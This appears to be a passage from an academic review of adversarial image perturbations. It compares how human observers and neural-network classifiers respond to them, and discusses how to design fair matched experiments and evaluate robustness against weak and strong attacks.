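Elsayed and colleagues used standard networks as surrogates. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks instead and found a much larger effect on people.

Gaziv and colleagues perturbed photographs of nine kinds of animal, including dogs, birds, frogs and crabs, using each of four versions of ResNet-50 as a surrogate. One version had standard training, and the other three had adversarial training at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The researchers recruited 119 people online, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of nine labels. To estimate how often each person clicked at random, the researchers mixed in pictures of a plain blue circle or triangle, which nobody should get wrong, and corrected that person's results accordingly.

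Perturbations from the standard network barely affected people, even at an ℓ2 size of 30, ten times the usual budget. Perturbations of the same size from the network trained with a budget of 3 changed about 90% of people's answers.

When Gaziv and colleagues used a targeted version of the attack to perturb the pictures towards a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. This rules out the possibility that the pictures had just become unrecognizable, which could also have explained the 90% figure, because someone guessing among nine labels would miss the original one 89% of the time. The attack also worked on photographs from other sources, with success rates of 51 to 55%, and on pictures of pure noise, with 70%.

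Adversarial training with a larger budget did not always make a network a better surrogate. Perturbations made with the network trained at a budget of 3 affected people more than those made with the network trained at a budget of 1, but the network trained at a budget of 10 needed larger perturbations for the same effect.

Gaziv and colleagues also showed the pictures to a second network of the same type as the surrogate, trained from different random starting weights. They call this the fairest comparison with people because nobody can run a white-box attack on a person. The pictures are a white-box attack on the surrogate but only a transfer attack on the second network and on people.

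For standard networks, the gap in this comparison is still huge, because the perturbations easily fool the second network but barely affect people. For networks trained with a budget of 3, the gap is much smaller. The perturbation typically has to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as it changes the second network's.

This factor of two may overstate how robust people are, because the second network shares its architecture and training data with the surrogate, while a person's visual system has a different structure and learned from different experience. Gaziv and colleagues therefore treat their results as lower limits on how much small perturbations can affect people, and they expect that networks that match people more closely could be used to make more effective perturbations.

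A twofold difference in distance is also small for label-only attacks. Under the simple model from the theory section, if people's boundaries were twice as far away as the robust network's, an attacker would need only about four times as many error-free answers.

A different kind of experiment also suggests that robust networks are more similar to people than standard networks are. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), researchers changed photographs in ways that left a network's response largely the same. People recognized the changed images much more often when the network was adversarially trained than when it was standard. The images that were easy or hard for people were also easy or hard for other adversarially trained networks, but for only some of the standard networks.

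### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether perturbations of ordinary sizes (ℓ∞ sizes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on a scale of 0 to 255) can affect people with unlimited viewing time. Few people would mistake a cat for a truck after such a small change, so the researchers used a more sensitive test. Participants saw two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class.

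They ran three main experiments of this kind, each with nearly 400 people:

- In the first, both pictures came from a photograph of a cat, for example, with one perturbed to look more like a cat to the surrogates and the other less. People chose the first about 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance.
- In the second, one picture had a perturbation towards a different class and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation. The bias towards the first picture was 5 to 7 points.
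- In the third, the two perturbations pointed towards different classes, such as "cat" and "truck", neither of which was in the photograph. People had to say which picture looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. The bias was again 5 to 7 points.

The third experiment is the most convincing, because people's choice between the same two pictures changed with the question. Someone who merely preferred the sharper or less distorted picture would have chosen the same one both times.

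At the smallest perturbation size, 2, which is half the customary ImageNet budget, people in the third experiment chose the picture the attacker intended 52% of the time, while a held-out network did so 85.3% of the time. Inattention can explain only a little of this gap. Even if people had guessed at random on half of the trials, they would have followed the perturbation on only 54% of the others. The network was still far more sensitive than people to these perturbations, even though the attacker had queried neither.

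Veerabadran and colleagues also compared two surrogates of similar accuracy, a convolutional network and a transformer. The bias was 1.5 points with the convolutional network and 2.5 with the transformer, a difference too small to be conclusive. But when people compared pictures from the two directly, they reliably judged the transformer's to look more like the intended class. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges in the photographs more closely, and the model itself relied somewhat more on shape.

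Brain scans also provide some evidence that people process these perturbations differently from ordinary noise. According to Veerabadran and colleagues, *Representation of White- and Black-Box Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that early visual areas represent the two differently. This difference alone doesn't show that the perturbations affect what people think they see.

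An earlier dispute shows that such results can depend heavily on the choice of questions. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict which label a network would give to an adversarial image, even when it looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and between images. They suspected that people, given only a few labels to choose from, were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for the choice of images and labels, agreement fell almost to chance.

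Veerabadran and colleagues gave people very limited choices, so a faint tint or texture might have been enough to sway a close decision. Their results show that the perturbations carry some information people can use, but not that people would name the wrong object if they could answer freely.

### Whether the picture still shows the same thing

If a perturbation turns a picture of a dog into a picture of a bird, a person who answers "bird" hasn't made a mistake. This objection matters most for the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, which had the largest effects on people and used perturbations with an ℓ2 size of 30.

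They reply that 30 is small compared with the distance between two ImageNet photographs of the size they used, which is typically about 130, and that random changes of up to 30 don't affect what people see. They also tried moving each picture the same distance towards a real photograph of the target animal, which produces a blend of roughly three quarters the original picture and one quarter the photograph. People chose the target animal no more often than before.

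The reply shows that perturbations made with the adversarially trained surrogate are unusually efficient at changing what people see. But a change can be small in ℓ2 distance and still add a new object. An ℓ2 budget of 30 is enough to change 1,200 pixels by half of their full range in all three colours. Those pixels could form an outline two pixels wide and 600 pixels long, easily enough for a simple bird in a picture 224 pixels across.

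Gaziv and colleagues found much the same effect at exposures from 100 to 800 milliseconds. That suggests the effect doesn't depend on brief viewing, but the result would also be expected if the pictures really did show the new animal, so longer viewing doesn't settle the matter either. Elsayed and colleagues foresaw that anyone who wants to fool people who have unlimited time to look will need a better source of correct labels than people's own judgement.

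Even the usual perturbation limits can change what a picture shows, at least when the picture is small. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports an attack on a very robust CIFAR-10 network with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The attack fooled the network on 2,629 of 10,000 pictures. Three members of the research team then labelled these pictures, as did GPT-4. The three people labelled about 64% correctly on average, around 25 percentage points below their accuracy on the clean versions.

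The team classed 727 of the pictures as invalid because hardly anyone could identify the original object. In about 280 of these, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. Excluding the invalid pictures raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The exact numbers are uncertain because only three people took part, all from the team, but some of the network's apparent failures were evidently reasonable answers.

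*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a similar effect in a less formal setting. A lecture audience saw perturbed pictures that had fooled a classifier, chose from a short list of labels, and agreed with the classifier's wrong answers. They labeled a perturbed picture of a house as a road and one of the sea as a mountain.

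The objection is much weaker against the studies with smaller effects. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people rarely mislabelled single pictures with perturbations of size 16 when they had time to look. The researchers also repeated the cat-and-dog test at size 32 with unlimited time. People still usually saw the original animal, mislabelling 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the controls. But the difference suggests that some of the effect at short exposures came from perturbations hiding useful parts of the picture.

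The clearest evidence that people make mistakes therefore comes from small effects. The large effects may not be mistakes, but they are still useful for comparing people with networks. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, the second network was given the same pictures as the people and also changed its answers. If the pictures really showed new animals, both were right to change their answers, and the experiment measures how closely they agree on the boundaries between animal categories.

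Networks can also fail in the opposite way and keep their answer when the object has disappeared. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, computed large perturbations designed to preserve a network's correct answer. On CIFAR-10, a standard network still labelled every picture correctly at an ℓ2 distance of 16, when the objects had dissolved into coloured noise. A second network labelled only 48.5% correctly, and five people in a pilot test also did much worse than the first network. Adversarial training did not prevent the problem. A network that never changes its answer would score perfectly on a robustness test with such pictures, even though its answers would no longer depend on anything a person could see.

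### Images on which classifiers disagree

An experimenter can generate new images at a network's decision boundary, rather than perturb photographs, and check whether people find them ambiguous too. Wei, Zhang and colleagues did this with handwritten digits in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025). They steered a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise, to produce some images that lay on a single classifier's boundary between two digits, such as 3 and 7, and others that one classifier labeled "3" and another labeled "7".

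Wei and colleagues collected 116,715 answers to 19,943 images from 246 people, who could choose any digit from 0 to 9. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers matched either of the two intended digits. They counted an image as a full success only if each of the two digits also received at least 10% of the answers.

This standard is lenient because each image received only about six answers, so one person who disagreed with the other five was enough to meet it. That person might have made an error. Online answers can be very noisy, and Wei and colleagues excluded 154 of their original 400 participants for getting too many ordinary digits wrong.

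However, the answers were consistent enough for a network to learn from. After Wei and colleagues trained their classifiers further on the pooled answers, the classifiers predicted new answers about 20 percentage points more accurately. Training on one person's answers added about 5 points for that person. This individual training improved predictions for 241 of the 246 people, so at least some of the disagreement reflects stable differences between individuals.

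The same research group found a similar pattern with facial expressions. In a study also titled *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated 1,678 faces that a network could not clearly classify as one of two emotions, such as fear or anger. They collected 22,450 answers from 66 people. For nearly 80% of the faces, most answers matched one or both of the intended emotions.

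These studies suggest that similar images are ambiguous to networks and people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarially trained networks also resolve the ambiguity as people do. They took four such networks and searched for images that two of them confidently labeled differently, for example one as a lion and the other as a race car. To keep the images fairly natural, they searched the outputs of an image generator. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each of the 1,008 images.

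Each of the four networks agreed with people on between 48.6% and 51.3% of the images designed to involve it. The average had to be 50%, because two networks disagreed on each image and a person had to choose one of their two answers, so exactly one network matched the person. One network could still have matched people well while the others did badly. In simulations where one network's predictions determined the human answers, that network's agreement was 85.5% to 87.9%, far higher than any network's agreement with real people.

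The attack was also unequal, because Reznik and colleagues searched for images using the two networks but no people. To find each image, they could test up to 11,000 candidates against the networks and use the networks' confidence values. They acknowledge that a person's judgement might also look odd on images designed to exploit it, and that their experiment can't rule this out.

Seventeen other adversarially trained networks provide a fairer comparison, because they weren't used in the search and, like the people, were shown only the finished images. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust accuracy in standard tests didn't predict which of these networks agreed with people more often.

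This doesn't contradict the results of Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to photographs, whereas Reznik and colleagues' images could be anywhere in the generator's range. An adversarially trained surrogate can be used to find changes that people notice even if its category boundaries differ from people's. If the boundaries do differ, a transfer attack will miss some of the changes that would affect people most.

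### Attacks that learn from people's answers

In all these comparisons, the experimenters finished making the perturbations or images before collecting any human responses to them. Nobody seems to have run the same adaptive label-only attack on both people and networks, although two experiments have used people's responses in a search for adversarial images.

In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), the attack is meant to fool a network, not people. The attacker repeatedly generates a few candidate images and can ask people which they prefer, so that the search favours changes that look small to a human eye.

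Wei and colleagues came closer to an adaptive attack on people. They had 18 people each label about 500 digits in a laboratory and trained a separate network on each person's answers. They then used pairs of these networks to generate new digits that the two corresponding people should read differently. Each pair of people saw about 180 of these digits.

The share of images on which the two people in a pair each chose a different one of the two intended digits rose by about 3 percentage points from the first round. Among those images, the share on which each person chose the digit intended for them rose by about 12 points. A few hundred labels were therefore enough to modestly improve an attack on a particular person. But the attacker updated the surrogates only once, and Wei and colleagues didn't run the same procedure with networks in place of people, so the gains can't show whether people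 or networks are easier to attack.

Small pictures like these digits, which have only 784 pixels each, could make a direct comparison practical. With 500 error-free answers about one digit, the formula for label-only attacks gives an expected cosine of 0.64 between the estimated and true gradients, compared with 0.046 for a colour photograph. If one answer in ten were wrong, the cosine for the digit would still be about 0.5. The experimenter would also need probes large enough for people to see, and a person whose judgement stayed consistent through hundreds of nearly identical versions.

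## Whether equal access makes the comparison fair

Suppose the same label-only attack, with the same small query budget, failed equally often on people and on a network. This would not necessarily mean that the network is as robust as the people, because the attack may have been too weak to find the mistakes of either. The dispute is over which sense of robustness from the first section should count, existence (whether a fooling image lies within the perturbation budget) or findability (whether the attacker can find one).

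### Failures that a weak attack misses

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, give a name to the gap between existence and findability. They call it the network's obscurity to an attack:

$$\text{Obscurity}(\theta, f) = L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$$

If the loss counts errors, L is the adversarial risk from the theory section for a network with weights θ. L̂ is the share of images that the network mislabels under attack f. When obscurity is high, the attack misses many images that would fool the network.

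Uesato and colleagues retested five defences with stronger attacks. The ℓ∞ limit was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy, original type of attack | Accuracy, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the picture with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 75% | about 10% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | just under 47% |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
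| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | about 1% |
| Cleaning the picture with a trained denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |

The denoiser in the last row had won a competition in which it faced more than 100 attackers who had no access to it. Its designers had also tested it with perturbations computed on the undefended classifier. Uesato and colleagues instead treated the denoiser and classifier as one network, attacked it with projected gradient descent, and fooled it on every image.

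Adversarial training was the exception. Against the adversarially trained network, the score-based attack SPSA was slightly weaker than the gradient attack, leaving the network with 51% accuracy. On only 0.2% of images, SPSA succeeded where the gradient attack had failed.

A defence can gain obscurity through gradient masking. OpenAI uses the term for a category of failed defences meant to deny the attacker a useful gradient. For example, suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 5 for "aeroplane" and 3 for "cat". The usual conversion turns this two-point lead into a confidence of 88%, and an attacker with the weights can calculate how each pixel affects that confidence. If the designer multiplies all scores by 100, the lead becomes 200 points and the computer rounds the confidence to exactly 100%. Tiny changes to the pixels no longer affect it, so the calculated gradient is zero and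 the one-step attack from the panda example leaves the picture unchanged.

The multiplication does not make the network more robust, because it does not change which score is highest. Every image keeps its label, so a label-only attack works as well as before. For this reason, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends trying at least one label-only attack on any new defence. If an attack without gradients succeeds where a gradient attack fails, the defence is probably masking its gradients. The label-only attack is a useful test only if it gets enough queries, and attacks without gradients often need more than 100,000.

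Such mistakes were common in 2018. The blog post *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (acolyer, 2018) summarizes a study by Athalye and colleagues of nine defences presented at one conference. Seven relied on hiding their gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh in part.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also explains why a few failed attacks are weak evidence of robustness. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem, but a capable attacker may find it on purpose. According to the paper, evaluators should therefore imagine an "infinitely thorough" attacker who takes as long as needed to develop the best attack. The paper applies the same standard to studies of the gap between people and machines.

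### The case for using the human scale

Nobody can test a person's robustness against an attacker with full access. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* calls the gap in robustness between people and machines "astonishingly large", but the networks it refers to were tested that way. All the evidence for human robustness comes from attacks that would count as weak against a network. If withstanding weak attacks proves nothing about a network's robustness, the same holds for a person.

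In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner (2019) uses the term anthropofabulation for the bias of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. He argues that researchers have examined the performance of AI systems sceptically but have rarely applied the same scepticism to the human standard. Assuming that no slight change to an image would fool a person may be an example of this bias, because nobody has been able to search for such changes properly.

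Researchers can't run white-box attacks on people. This is a good reason to avoid confident claims about human robustness, but a weaker reason to ignore the failures these attacks find in networks. If a gradient attack finds an image that fools a network, that image exists regardless of what we know about human vision. Leaving it out would make the comparison equal only by discarding what we know about the network. It seems better to keep the network's result and treat the person's measured robustness as an upper bound.

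Findability also matters apart from any comparison with people. A company that runs a spam filter mainly wants to know whether spammers can get past it, and spammers don't have the filter's weights. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accepts limited queries as a legitimate assumption about an attacker, and notes that a test of such a filter should look very different from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision system. Uesato and colleagues likewise count the denoiser's success in the competition as real progress against attackers without access to the weights, even though it had no robustness to attackers with access.

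The safety gained by restricting attackers to human-level access depends on the whole system, including the query limit and the secrecy of the weights. An attacker can get around a limit of 100 queries per account by using 20 accounts, which allow 2,000 queries in total. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests that a defence should rely only on secrets that are easy to replace and impossible to extract with queries. A large network's weights are a poor secret by this standard, because training a new network is expensive and an attacker can train a surrogate on the old one's answers.

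### Lessons from comparing other abilities

Psychologists have long had to compare minds that they can't test in the same way. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends borrowing their distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. For example, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they expect things to fall, and that they drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models.

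Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer: give machines human limitations, give people machine limitations, or adapt the task to each. As an example of the first, he cites the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, in which pictures passed through a model of the eye before reaching the surrogate networks.

Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, describe a difference between humans and machines that vanished when they adapted the task. Researchers in an earlier study had cropped and blurred photographs step by step to find the smallest piece in which most people could still recognize the object. With any further reduction, the share of people who recognized it fell by 0.71 on average. For machines it fell by only 0.14, and the earlier researchers concluded that human vision relies on features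 that machines lack.

However, the researchers had chosen those pieces by testing people. Funke and colleagues repeated the search for the smallest recognizable pieces, this time testing a network. Its confidence in the correct label fell by 0.99 at the last reduction. The network was as sensitive as people to losing a little more of the picture, but it needed different pieces.

Most experiments with adversarial images have the same imbalance in the other direction. The experimenter searches for images that fool a network, then shows them to people. People who resist these images may have other weaknesses. The cropping experiment shows that a large difference can come entirely from whose weaknesses the experimenter looked for, though it doesn't prove that people have these other weaknesses.

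The comparison also depends on how people are allowed to answer. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) studied distorted voice commands that a speech recognition program recognized but that people seemed to hear as noise. In an earlier test, nobody had been able to write down the words. Lepori and Firestone asked easier questions with two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. People could tell a command from the same recording played backwards 70.6% of the time. They chose the missing last word of a familiar phrase correctly 67.6% of the time and solved spoken sums such as "six minus two" 64.6% of the time.

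These scores are far from perfect, so the program still understood the commands better than people did. But the result is a reason for caution about tests that record only people's labels. A perturbation can affect what someone sees without changing the label they choose, as Veerabadran and colleagues found with their side-by-side pictures. Such tests would miss the effect and make people look more robust than they are.

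Equal scores can be misleading too. Funke and colleagues trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it was right on 99.95% of new images of the same kind, compared with 88.4% for people. When they changed the lines from black to white, people still scored 90.5%, but the network fell almost to chance. The network was using a different method from people, and the first test could not show this.

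A difference found in one careful comparison can still disappear in the next. Firestone's example of a deep difference was that people easily judge whether two shapes are the same, while nine networks trained on such problems did little better than chance. Even the best of them could not solve one problem after training on a million examples. Funke and colleagues then found that a larger network, already trained on ImageNet, learned such tasks well from 28,000 examples. With only 1,000, it did worse on them than on other tasks, but people have a lifetime of visual experience before the test, so this doesn't establish a difference either.

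Firestone's distinction between performance and competence also applies to robustness. The baby's clumsy hands make it seem to know less than it does, while a small query budget makes a classifier seem more robust than it is by limiting the examiner's search for mistakes. Giving the attacker equal access to a network and a person equalizes the conditions for performance, but it may leave the competence of both unknown.

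### Two classifiers with the same score

A constructed example shows what we can and can't infer from such a score. Networks A and B both correctly label 1,000 colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. The attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 3.0 and, as in the earlier illustrations, the decision boundaries are flat and the answers contain no errors. For 100 of the photographs, both networks have a boundary only 0.05 away. For the other 900, A's nearest boundary is 0.25 away, well within the budget, and B's is 6 away, outside it.

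With 100 queries per photograph, a label-only attacker uses 26 to find the boundary, 73 to estimate its direction and one to check the result. The estimate has an expected cosine of about 0.018 with the true direction, which is enough to cross a boundary up to about 0.053 away. The attack therefore succeeds on the same 100 photographs for both networks. To fool A on the rest, the attacker needs a cosine of 0.083, which takes nearly 1,700 queries. A surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the true direction would also work.

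| What the attacker has | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 queries | 90% | 90% |
| 2,000 queries | 0% | 90% |
| A surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 | 0% | 90% |
| The weights | 0% | 90% |

Someone who sees only the first row has no reason to think the network is more likely to be B than A, because both would get the same score. They can infer that the boundary is probably more than about 0.05 away, or a sixtieth of the perturbation budget, for the 900 photographs that survived, but the true robust accuracy could still be anything from 0 to 90%.

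The score also supports the practical claim that A and B are equally safe if the owner can hold attackers to 100 queries and the attackers have no surrogate and no better method. A's safety is real under those conditions, but an attacker with a good surrogate would eliminate it without making B any less safe.

Now suppose that a person also scores 90% with 100 queries per photograph. Comparing this with A's 0% under a white-box attack doesn't fairly show that the person is more robust, because A also scores 90% with the same access. The matching scores don't show that the person is as vulnerable as A either, because B scores 90% too. A researcher can find out how vulnerable a network is by running the attacks in the lower rows of the table. For a person, the attack in the last row is impossible, 2,000 queries about one photograph are barely practical, and nobody knows the cosine of the surrogate.

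The person's score is even less informative if some answers are wrong. If 25% of answers are randomly wrong, finding the boundary takes about 137 queries by the earlier estimate, so an attacker with 100 queries runs out before measuring the boundary's direction. Even if the person's boundary were 0.05 away on all 1,000 photographs, the attack would probably fail on most of them.

Uesato and colleagues suggest asking, before any test, whether the attack would find fooling images if they existed. With 100 queries, the attack on A would not, so the number of queries at which A and B begin to differ is more informative than their shared score at 100. If the person kept resisting after A had failed under the same conditions, including the same error rate, there would then be some evidence that the person was less like A.

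### What a matched experiment has to equalize

People and the network should do the same task. If people have to decide whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, a network with 1,000 classes should have to make the same choice, for example by adding up its scores for all the breeds of each. The experimenter should also use pictures that people and the network label equally accurately before the attack. No experiment can match people's lifetime of experience, so any conclusion has to allow for it.

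People and the network should choose from the same list of answers, because the list's length affects how easily the label changes and how often a guess is right. If people compare two pictures side by side, the network can do the same by choosing the picture with the higher score for the class in question.

The perturbation should be equally visible to humans and the network. As Firestone points out, an 8-bit display removes the smallest perturbations, and the eye may blur away others. The network should therefore receive the image as displayed, passed through a filter that imitates the eye. Since no filter is perfect, the experimenter should also test both humans and the network with random changes of the same size.

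The query budget should apply to each picture rather than to the whole session, because 500 answers spread over 500 pictures give an attacker very little information about any one of them. If 100 people each answer one question about a picture, they should be compared with 100 different networks answering once each, because a single network's 100 answers would be much more consistent than those of 100 people.

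To match the noise, the experimenter can show people some pictures more than once, measure how often their answers change, and make the network's labels change at random equally often. People also make more errors as time passes. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that an algorithm, by contrast, can repeat a task many times without getting tired. The experimenter should therefore measure people's errors throughout the session and raise the network's error rate to match. If people's judgement drifts as they practise, the network's decision boundary should drift too.

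Surrogate quality is the hardest condition to match. An experimenter who increases a surrogate's perturbation until people change their answers measures only r/γ, where r is the distance to their boundary and γ is the surrogate's cosine. The twofold difference that Gaziv and colleagues found could therefore mean that people's boundaries were twice as far away as the second network's, or that they were equally far away and the surrogate's cosine was half as large for people. A researcher with the weights can measure r and γ separately for the second network, but nobody can yet do so for people.

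A short path is easier to interpret than a long one. If a small perturbation changes people's answers, their boundary is at least that close, however poor the surrogate is. The experimenter can also repeat the test on the network using surrogates that resemble it to different degrees, to see how much the result depends on the resemblance.

The experiment also needs a network already known to be vulnerable. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends trying every new attack on defences that others have already broken, to check that the attack works. Under the same restrictions, the attack should fool a standard network much more often than an adversarially trained one. If it fools both about equally often, the researchers should increase the query budget or use smaller pictures before testing people.
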